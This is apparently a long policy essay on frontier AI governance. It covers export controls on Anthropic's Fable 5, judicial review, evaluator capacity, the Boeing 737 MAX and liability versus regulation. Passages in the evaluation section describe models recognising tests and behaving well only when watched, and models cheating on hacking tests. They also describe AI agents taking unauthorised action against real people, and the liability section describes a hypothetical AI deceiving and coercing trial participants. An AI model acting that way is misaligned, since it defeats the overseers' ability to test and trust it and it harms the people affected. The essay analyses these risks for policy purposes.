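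Another court took a different view of a related measure, which the Pentagon had imposed on Anthropic under a separate rule. In September, a divided appeals court panel in Washington held that national security concerns justified the measure, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. When the same court refused to pause the measure in April, it weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage how the military buys AI during a war. A challenge to the Fable 5 order would probably have met similar caution, especially in Washington, where Legion sued.

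Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This argument is risky for the government because judges defer to agencies for their technical expertise, and an agency that says it cannot evaluate a model has less claim to that deference.

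Lin's findings on notice and retaliation rest on the Constitution, so the export control exemption would not have blocked similar claims over Fable 5. Anthropic was better placed than Legion to bring such claims. It could have cited Hegseth, who celebrated the controls and wrote that they proved the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes.

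### What a reviewable order would have contained

| Step | What a judge would look for | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | A test, known in advance, for which models the government will block | An official told a reporter that Mythos had set the bar, but nobody published a definition |
| Evidence | A record of what officials knew when they acted | Anthropic got verbal evidence and reviewed a report it believed officials had relied on |
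| Reasons | An explanation that connects the evidence to the restriction | Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave no supporting facts |
| Proportion | A restriction that fits the danger | A worldwide licence requirement that shut both models down for everyone |
| Appeal | A quick decision by someone who did not issue the order | Talks with the government that had imposed the controls |

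The missing criteria were the biggest problem, because they made everything else harder to judge. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two tests the government could have used. The government could block a model only if the model adds to what attackers can already do with other tools, or it could block any model with a sufficiently dangerous ability. Anthropic's defence works well under the first test but hardly at all under the second. Hoefer thinks both tests are defensible, because blocking one of many similar models achieves little, but waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean acting too late. A court couldn't choose between the tests, but it could insist that the department pick one and apply it to OpenAI and Google as well.

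The government can fairly argue that it cannot publish evidence showing how to defeat a model's safeguards. Judges regularly handle this problem by reading classified material in private. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for withholding the evidence from Anthropic, which had built the safeguards and had to fix them.

American law has no general rule that an order must be proportionate, although *State Farm* requires agencies to consider obvious alternatives. Fable 5 already sent some security questions to an older model, and the government could have asked Anthropic to send all of them there for a few weeks. The government's best reply is Sacks's claim that it offered Anthropic the chance to fix the problem and Amodei refused. Trying a mild measure first strengthens the case for a severe one, but nobody could have trained and tested a new filter in 90 minutes. EU courts apply a proportionality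 test, so a developer that the European Commission ordered to withdraw a model could argue more directly that a milder order would have been enough.

The department's regulations normally let a company ask the head of BIS to reconsider a decision, but that would have been awkward here because the order came from his superior. In a real emergency, the government may act first and hear objections later. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court let the city seize poultry it considered rotten without first holding a hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. The same reasoning could support an order to suspend Fable 5 for a few days, but it gives less support to an indefinite suspension with no hearing at any stage.

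### The request to delay GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, the government also influenced the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, without issuing an order. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would first release the model to a small group of partners. Sam Altman said the administration had approved the partners (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a short-term step but said it should not become the long-term default (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

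This was a milder restriction than the one on Fable 5, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to start slowly. It was also almost impossible to challenge, because courts usually review an agency's action only if it is final and has legal consequences. OpenAI would have broken no law by refusing a request, and review under Executive Order 14409 was also voluntary.

A threat can make a request unlawful. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. OpenAI could have pointed out that the request came two weeks after the government shut down a rival's model. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process. But courts have not decided whether releasing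 a model is speech, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release is unlikely to sue.

Customers who had to wait would have even less chance in court. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court rejected the case because the users could not show that the platforms had acted under government pressure rather than for their own reasons. OpenAI's customers would face the same problem. So the more informally the government restricts a model, the less likely a court is to examine what it did, which gives officials a reason to act informally.

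### Lawful orders and safe models

If Legion had won, the judge would have set the order aside without finding that Fable 5 was safe. A judge can find that an agency ignored some evidence without knowing the right answer. The department could then have issued a better order, as the agency did after *State Farm*, when the Court sent back its rule on airbags and seatbelts and it adopted a new version the following year.

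Even this limited check has some value, because an official who expects to explain an order to a judge has to write down the evidence, consider whether a narrower restriction would work and be ready to say why one company's model is different from another's. That preparation would have been useful on 12 June. But the controls lasted only 18 days, and most court cases take far longer. A judge can suspend an order within days if the harm is serious and the claim looks strong, though judges hesitate to do this when the government says national security is at stake.

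Judicial review also does much more for developers and their customers when a government blocks a model than for the people at risk when it lets a dangerous one through. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners wanted the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts normally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law, so people at risk from a model can rarely challenge a government's failure to act. If Commerce had read Amazon's report and done nothing, a hospital that feared an attack could not have asked a judge to make the department act.

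## Who knows enough to judge

If Legion's challenge to the Fable 5 order had gone ahead, the judge would have depended on what the Commerce Department, Anthropic and Amazon reported about the model, because a court cannot test a model itself. Others who judge a release have a similar problem, since people with no stake in the decision usually know less about a frontier model than those who profit from releasing it.

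Nobody has everything needed to judge a deployment decision well: access to the model and the developer's records, the skill to interpret them, enough time, and no stake in the answer.

| Judge | Access | Technical skill | Time | Freedom from interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Complete | Highest | Weeks, with a launch date approaching | Lowest |
| Independent evaluator | Whatever the developer grants | High | Often days | Partial, because it needs the developer's cooperation |
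| Regulator | Voluntary in the US and UK, compulsory in the EU | High, but in small teams | Days or weeks before a launch | No profit motive, but political pressure |
| Court | Compulsory once a lawsuit is under way | Low, so it relies on experts | Years | Highest |

### Developers and outside evaluators

A developer can run any test, read every log and question the engineers who trained the model. It can still miss things, as OpenAI's engineers did when they did not understand what the unauthorised traffic in May 2026 meant. But the developer's stake in the outcome is a bigger problem, because it also chooses which results to publish.

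Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) gives a small example. In the first archived version of its launch announcement, OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, at 4.2%. Three hours later, OpenAI had changed the figure to 2%. It had also lowered the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%, so Astra's rate went from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of how the available model performed. The new figures may well be more accurate, but readers couldn't check them because only OpenAI had the underlying results, and it reports its safety tests in the same way.

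Independent evaluators don't earn money from a launch, but they depend on the company that does. Nguyen and colleagues note that developers grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. An evaluator whose report embarrasses a developer may get less access next time. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted to a related worry. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI have more time and see more, but they still need the companies' permission to be there.

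The pool of specialists is also small. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, helped Singer and colleagues write their report on California's frontier AI law and has since joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, the critic of licensing, advised on the same report and now works for OpenAI. A third contributor moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Nothing suggests these moves affected the report, and they spread useful knowledge. But a reviewer who might want a job with a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

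### What the government testers have to work with

The main public bodies are CAISI in the United States, AISI in Britain and the European Commission's AI Office. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its mandate is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

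| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $10 million, plus a $10 million loan over two years | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 40 by May 2026 |
| AISI | £66 million | More than 100 technical staff | More than 30 systems in about two years |
| EU AI Office | No separate figure for model testing | More than 140, with over 40 in the AI safety unit | No published total |

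The British budget and staff numbers are AISI's own, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the number of systems. The American total comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which adds that developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports the loan and the comparison of staff. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave the EU staff numbers in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower number for the safety unit.

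The last column is a poor measure of quality, since an "evaluation" can mean an afternoon of automated questions or months of attempted attacks. Transformer points out that recent system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by CAISI. That suggests a real difference, although CAISI may have reported some findings privately, since its agreements allow classified testing.

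Money affects whom these bodies can hire. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's top science official, told Congress that good testers could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House bill would double CAISI's yearly funding to $20 million, but its sponsor thinks the agency needs closer to $100 million. Governments have some knowledge that companies lack. Khan mentions classified intelligence and weapons expertise, but says that American officials still lack guaranteed access to models, the latest testing methods and the developers' own talent.

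CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in April 2026. In June, Senator Budd's office asked the administration in its *CAISI Letter* (2026) about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Two former officials said in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that CAISI's staff have since been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more money and influence, while others fear that officials will soften its findings.

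Skilled testers also achieve little if decision-makers ignore their results. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days before the government forced it offline, but the results apparently had little effect on the decision.

Europe has more legal power but less capacity. The AI Office sent developers its first formal demands for information in late August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. But tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Britain has the largest specialist team of the three but no power to compel developers.

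### How courts borrow expertise

Judges and jurors mostly learn about technical matters from experts whom the two sides hire. In federal courts the judge first has to decide whether the jury should hear each expert at all, under a test from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). In that case, two families blamed a drug for morning sickness for their children's birth defects, and their experts relied on animal studies and new analyses of old data. The Supreme Court told judges to check that an expert's method is reliable. They can ask:

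- whether anyone can test the method, and whether anyone has
- whether other specialists have reviewed it
- how often it gives the wrong answer
- whether the field generally accepts it

No single answer settles the matter. The Court extended the approach to engineers and other technical experts in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999).

Suppose the family of the hospital patient who died sues Rowan, the imaginary developer, in a federal court. One of their experts hires 200 testers to attack Rowan's safeguards and reports how many succeed. The court should readily admit that evidence, because Rowan can repeat the experiment. A second expert estimates that the model had a 1 in 400 chance each year of enabling a billion-dollar attack. That estimate is much harder to admit, because nobody knows how often such estimates are right. *Daubert* could therefore exclude the number on which a safety case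 depends. The rule applies to Rowan's experts too, but losing an expert usually hurts the claimant more, because the claimant has the burden of proof.

State courts have their own rules for expert testimony. In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which is in state court, the judge must exclude speculative opinions under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) and must ask whether specialists generally accept a new scientific technique. Many methods for testing AI are too new to have gained that acceptance.

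A federal judge can also appoint a neutral expert. In 1996, facing thousands of claims that silicone breast implants caused disease, Judge Sam Pointer appointed a panel of four scientists. They reported two years later that the evidence did not support the main claims. But judges rarely do this. In a Federal Judicial Center survey from the early 1990s, about a fifth of federal judges said they had ever appointed an expert. In an AI case, the judge would also struggle to find someone who knows frontier models well and has never worked for a developer, received its funding or owned its shares.

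Courts have found other ways to get technical help. The 2002 settlement of the government's antitrust case against Microsoft set up a committee of three software experts, who could inspect the company's source code and interview its staff. A similar committee could monitor an AI developer's test environment, so the judge would not have to understand it.

### Why better access doesn't solve everything

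Even a judge with unlimited access would face unsolved problems. Ziosi and colleagues say that scientists have no stable consensus on how to manage the risks of frontier AI, partly because the technology changes so fast.

One problem is that models can recognise tests. AISI put an AI agent in a closed test environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

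A test can be almost worthless if the model recognises it as a test. Suppose a model takes an unauthorised action on 1 in 100 real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it knows it is being tested. If it never recognised a test, it would have less than a 1% chance of passing all 500 tests in an evaluation. If it recognised 90% of them, only the other 50 could reveal the misbehaviour, and it would have a 60% chance of passing all 500. If it did pass them all, the evaluator would report 500 tests and no failures in either case.

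Tests can also miss a model's abilities when too little is spent on them. A model often does better when it can work for longer, which costs money. AISI warned in July 2026 that cheaper tests risk understating what models can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An underfunded regulator will run fewer tests, and the results will also tend to be too reassuring.

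Cheating distorts results in the other direction, since a model that finds the answer key looks more capable than it is. AISI found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. An evaluator can detect cheating by reading the records of what the model did, unless they are too long for people to read, as they were in the Hugging Face investigation.

Testing can even cause the harm it is meant to prevent, and moving tests from developers to a government laboratory doesn't remove that danger. In 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

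### How often experts agree

Two experts with the same evidence may still disagree. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this disagreement for a related judgement, whether a proposed piece of AI safety research is worth doing. Four experienced researchers independently scored each group of model-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

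Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. After discussion, agreement rose to 68%, counting only the scores that researchers were strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues measured agreement between people in different discussion pairs, so the increase can't simply come from one researcher persuading a partner. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

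The final benchmark contains 92 comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points. Researchers agreed with its labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and almost every model's score was statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

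These numbers provide little direct evidence about release decisions. A reviewer of a release has test results to examine and judges one model against a standard, whereas the researchers were comparing ideas that nobody had tried. One LessWrong commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Baig and colleagues also chose comparisons in which people were confident and rated the two proposals far apart, so 77% is probably higher than agreement on a typical pair. That figure measures agreement rather than accuracy, because the study had no independent way to find out which proposal was better.

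The study is more useful as evidence about how to run a review. Reviewers should each reach their own view first, then discuss it and record how confident they are, since some of their disagreement may come from misreading. The study is also a reason not to let a model decide whether a safety case is convincing, even if the model can help people search the evidence.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can go wrong when a regulator with strong legal powers relies on the developer for its knowledge. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people.

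The MAX's engines were bigger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down when a single sensor showed it was too high. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it.

**How the FAA delegated the work.** American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) appoint a manufacturer's own employees to check on its behalf that a new plane meets the rules. At Boeing, an FAA office of fewer than 50 people oversaw about 1,500 such employees. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. This was not obviously reckless, because the FAA had relied on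 manufacturers' staff for decades while flying became much safer, and it could never have hired enough engineers to repeat all their work.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, in which it could move the tail stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, where it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents to the FAA describing the change. The agency's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the people who decided how much training pilots needed said they were unaware of it.

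Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training, although a jury later acquitted the only one prosecutors charged.

Some of the most important evidence stayed inside Boeing. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS came on by mistake, and judged that the outcome would be catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. A House of Representatives committee found that several Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the ten-second response, and that the FAA did not hear of it.

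An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about the 737 MAX's MCAS software to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Boeing had given separate groups fragments of information about the software, making it hard for anyone to see the whole. In *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the House committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy, and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". The committee also cited an internal Boeing survey in which 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure.

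Ignorance was only part of the problem. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate.

**What Congress changed.** The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that can move the plane without a command from the pilot. The FAA now approves the individual employees of manufacturers who act on its behalf, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. The FAA may still delegate work to manufacturers, but it may not delegate certain decisions about critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how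 pilots will react. In 2024 an expert panel required by the Act found that Boeing had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate, for instance through pay.

### What carries over to AI

The late change to the MAX is the part of its story most relevant to AI, because AI developers also adjust models and safeguards until shortly before launch. An evaluator may therefore have tested something different from what the public gets. A regulator needs to know about any change that could affect its conclusions, and the person relying on the old version has to be told.

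An AI safety case may rest on assumptions much like Boeing's four-second one, such as that a monitor will stop a dangerous agent in time or that engineers will understand an alert when they see it. OpenAI's experience with the traffic in May suggests that reviewers should test the people as well as the software. Developers should also have to hand over results that contradict their case, like the ten-second test, because outsiders can't ask for a document they don't know exists.

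Frontier AI regulators would start from a weaker position than the FAA. The FAA's office had fewer than 50 people to oversee one manufacturer, while the EU's safety unit has about 40 to oversee all frontier developers. The FAA also had detailed rules and decades of accident reports. Investigators could explain exactly why MCAS had pushed the nose down. Nobody can yet explain a frontier model's behaviour that exactly, so more documents would help an AI regulator less than they would have helped the FAA.

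In other ways AI is easier to oversee. Returning the MAX to service in the United States took 20 months, whereas a developer can change a hosted model's safeguards in days or switch the model off within hours. Unlike Boeing's reviewers, METR's staff at Anthropic don't depend on the company they review for their pay or promotion. But they can only publish what they find, while Boeing's reviewers could refuse to sign on the FAA's behalf.

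### The mistakes each judge is likely to make

Developers are most likely to release too early. They have the evidence, but they also face a launch date and competitors, and they have long been attached to their own design. They sometimes resist these pressures, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Because the pressures favor release, a developer's decision to hold a model back is stronger evidence than its decision to release one.

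Independent evaluators are most likely to give false reassurance, often without writing anything untrue. An evaluator may report that it found no serious problem in three days, and readers may conclude that there isn't one. A good report therefore has to describe what the evaluator could not test, as Apollo's did for Astra.

**Regulators** that depend on the developer for information will tend to approve things they don't understand, as the FAA did. They may also overreact when they suddenly learn of a danger from someone else, which is a fair criticism of the Fable 5 order. Officials with a permanent power to refuse approval would probably become too cautious over time, because the public blames them when something they approved causes a disaster but rarely notices the benefits they delayed.

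Courts are most likely to condemn a reasonable decision that turned out badly, because of hindsight. They will also miss careless releases that happen to cause no harm, and may reject a good claim because the science behind it is too unsettled to pass *Daubert*.

Developers, evaluators and regulators mostly rely on the same kinds of tests, so a model that can detect those tests could mislead all of them at once. A court is less likely to be misled because it can also consider internal messages and evidence of what the model did in real use. However, by the time a case reaches court, someone has usually been hurt.

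## Before or after harm: approval and liability compared

Courts usually act after harm has occurred, and how much that matters depends on the kind of harm. Economists have long studied the choice between controlling dangers such as pollution and unsafe drugs with rules set before people act and making people pay for the harm afterwards.

### Shavell's four factors

The standard analysis comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four things that decide which approach works better:

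- whether the firm or the regulator knows more about the risk
- whether the firm could pay for all the harm it might do
- whether anyone would sue it
- how much each system costs to run

A companion paper, Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the first three into a simple model. A firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that would do harm h. If the firm always had to pay for the harm in full, it would minimise x + p(x) × h. That is also the total cost to society, so the firm would take the right amount of care. But a firm with assets y can't pay more than y, and it pays only if somebody sues, which happens with probability q. It therefore minimises x + p(x) × q × (the smaller of h and y), and spends too little on care whenever q is below 1 or y is below h.

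In the model, the regulator can make every firm take care, even the poorest, but it can't tell which firms are the most dangerous, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm. That standard is too strict for the safe firms and too lax for the dangerous ones.

Liability can do better than a uniform standard even when firms might not be sued and couldn't pay for all the harm they might do. In Shavell's numerical example, firms could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Liability did better than the uniform standard when firms had $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of being sued, but worse when they had $60,000 and a 50% chance.

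Frontier AI developers know their own models best, which favours liability, but less than it first appears. In Shavell's model, regulators do worse because one rule has to fit many different firms. There are only about five frontier developers, so a regulator with enough staff and access could examine each AI model separately. Governments also have intelligence that developers lack, and when Shavell extends his model to let the regulator know something about the danger that firms underestimate, the case for regulation gets stronger.

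The chance of being sued varies with the type of harm. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is the leading advocate of using liability to control catastrophic risk from AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, expects many AI harms to be traceable to a particular system, unlike the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. But he accepts that liability won't work for some harms. For example, if Meta publishes a model that helps Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI responds by rushing out something dangerous, nobody could realistically hold Meta liable.

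Running costs matter least in this comparison. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But those costs arise only after harm, whereas a regulator has to review safe releases too. With so few developers, even a $100 million agency would cost little compared with the possible losses.

That leaves the firm's ability to pay, which matters most for catastrophes.

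### A harm too large to pay for

Suppose a developer can launch a model now or spend some months making it safer. The delay would cost the developer $5 billion and cut the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. It would reduce the expected harm to society by $9 billion (0.9% of $1 trillion), so the delay is worth $4 billion more than it costs.

The developer's calculation is different if it has only $50 billion to lose. Waiting saves it 0.9% of $50 billion, or $0.45 billion, but costs it $5 billion. It will launch now, even if it is rational and certain that the courts would hold it responsible.

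| | Catastrophe | Harm the developer can pay for | Same harm, but victims recover in only half of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the harm | $1 trillion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Chance without and with the delay | 1% and 0.1% | 10% and 1% | 10% and 1% |
| Cost of the delay | $5 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected harm avoided | $9 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Developer's expected saving | $0.45 billion | $1.8 billion | $0.9 billion |
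| What the developer does | Launches now | Waits | Launches now |

Liability works in the middle column because the developer would have to pay the whole $20 billion. No official has to estimate the risk or order the delay.

Liability fails in the last column, but a court could correct this with Shavell's remedy, which divides the damages by the probability of having to pay them. If victims recover in half of cases, the court doubles the award to $40 billion. The developer's expected saving from waiting goes back up to $1.8 billion, so it waits. The remedy doesn't help with the catastrophe, because the developer would already lose everything it has.

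In the first column, the threat of liability would make the developer wait only if it had about $556 billion to lose. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is worth more than that, so liability might restrain Google but not a smaller rival considering the same risk. If the catastrophe would destroy the courts or leave nobody to sue, liability wouldn't deter a company of any size.

### When nobody knows what a court will require

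*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) shows that liability for negligence can lead to too little care or too much when people can't predict what a court will call careless. This may happen even when a developer can pay for the harm it causes.

More care makes an accident less likely or less severe, and it also makes a court less likely to find the firm negligent if an accident happens. When the firm knows roughly what the court will demand, a little extra care can remove nearly all its liability, so it takes more care than it should. The firm takes less care when the court could demand almost anything, because extra care then gives little protection.

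Suppose Rowan, the imaginary developer, pays $10 million for each week of testing. The table gives its expected costs in three situations. In the first, Rowan thinks a court will require between 9 and 11 weeks. In the second, it thinks the court could require between 0 and 20 weeks. The third is the same as the second, except that a regulator has set a minimum of five weeks. Every length within each range is equally likely.

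| Weeks of testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Rowan's cost, court requires 9–11 weeks | Rowan's cost, court requires 0–20 weeks | Same, with a five-week legal minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $94m | $154m | $154m | $126m | $148m |
| 8 | $66m | $146m | $146m | **$120m** | $133m |
| 10 | $44m | **$144m** | $122m | $122m | **$129m** |
| 12 | $28m | $148m | **$120m** | $131m | $135m |

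Ten weeks is best for society. Rowan tests for twelve when the standard is fairly clear, and for eight when it is very unclear.

The five-week minimum brings Rowan back to ten weeks of testing, even though Rowan was already testing for longer than five, because it changes what Rowan expects from a court. A judge is unlikely to accept less testing than the law requires, so Rowan can no longer hope for a very lenient one, and its chance of losing at eight weeks goes up. If the regulator instead set the minimum at ten weeks, which seems like the correct number, Rowan would test for twelve. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that a minimum used alongside liability should generally be lower than the level of care society wants. Where liability alone already produces too much care, a minimum can only make things worse.

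Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) found a gap in the paper's proof. One way to close it is to assume, as in the table, that a court's view of the required care does not affect the size of the damages. They call this assumption mild.

Frontier AI is probably one of the unclear cases, since no court has said how much testing a developer owes the public. An earlier version of the paper, by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), gives genetic engineering as an example of a new technology with this problem. But developers may expect juries to be harsh after a disaster, which would push them towards too much care.

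The case for a low minimum standard depends on the firm being able to pay. Shavell also finds that liability lets a regulator relax its standard, but only while the threat of paying damages still influences firms. For a $1 trillion catastrophe that threat is too weak, so preventing one depends almost entirely on the regulator's standard. A sensible law would therefore be strict about catastrophic risks and more relaxed about harms that developers can afford to pay for.

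### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes that when a model does modest harm that could easily have been far worse, courts should make its developer pay punitive damages (money beyond what compensates the victims) for the risk of catastrophe.

His example is an AI system running a clinical trial that deceives and coerces 100 people into taking part. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, for $10 million in total. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, which is an expected loss of $2 billion, so it awards each victim another $20 million. The developer can pay this but could never pay for the catastrophe itself.

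The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face looks like the sort of near miss Weil has in mind. The agents did limited damage, but the way they did it suggests that a more capable group with worse aims could do much more.

The proposal depends heavily on how often near misses happen. The $2 billion award fully covers the risk only if every such deployment produces a near miss. If only one in four does, the award has to be $8 billion. In the earlier example, launching at once created $10 billion of expected harm, so a developer with $50 billion could pay the required award as long as at least one launch in five produced a near miss. If near misses were rarer, the developer would again have too little money for liability to work.

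Weil acknowledges this limit. In the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, he also accepts that developers might learn to prevent small, embarrassing incidents without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He would tie the damages closely to precautions that reduce the risk of both, which is sensible but would require a court to know which precautions those are.

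American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In Weil's example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. A statute could remove the need to prove malice, but it would still have to satisfy the Constitution.

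In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) adds that juries' estimates of catastrophes that did not happen would vary wildly, and that a developer facing so unpredictable a penalty might prefer to spend money on lawyers. Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risk earlier and with less evidence, because a jury has already seen one system fail. He is right about the evidence, but a regulator, unlike a jury, can revise its estimate for the next model.

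### Strict liability

Weil would also apply strict liability, under which developers pay for harm even if they were careful. This solves the problem in the testing table. Rowan would pay for all the harm it caused, whatever a judge thought of its testing, so its costs would match society's and it would choose ten weeks of testing.

Strict liability also covers decisions that negligence does not. Shavell points out that under negligence, a firm that takes due care avoids liability however often it engages in a dangerous activity, so it engages in that activity too much. A developer might test every model properly and still release too many. Weil thinks strict liability would also encourage research into new safety methods, because courts applying negligence only expect developers to use methods that already exist.

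Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that the rule could discourage innovation, because developers would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits directly than let developers leave others to pay for the harm.

Strict liability doesn't solve the problem of a developer that can't pay. The $0.45 billion in the catastrophe example is already based on the developer losing everything whenever the catastrophe happens, whether or not it was careless.

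### Compulsory insurance

Governments often require people who might not be able to pay for an accident to carry insurance or hold enough assets. Shavell (2005) gives driving, hazardous waste, construction and banking as examples. Weil wants developers to carry insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer that couldn't buy a policy or raise the money to cover itself couldn't deploy.

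In theory this fixes the incentive. An insurer that covered the whole $1 trillion would charge at least $10 billion if the developer launched at once, and $1 billion if it waited. Waiting would save the developer $9 billion in premiums, more than the $5 billion the delay would cost.

But no insurer could pay out $1 trillion. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists a limit on the maximum loss among the usual conditions for insuring anything. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report with contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) think cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if the industry cooperates. A $5 billion policy would reduce the cost of waiting by only $45 million. For the premium alone to justify the delay, the policy would have to cover about $556 billion.

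Insurers also have trouble pricing the risk. Trout and colleagues note that more than 80% of deployments depend on three companies' models, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. The technology changes faster than insurers can collect loss records. Trout and colleagues suggest using test results instead, but insurers would then have the same problem as everyone else who relies on tests.

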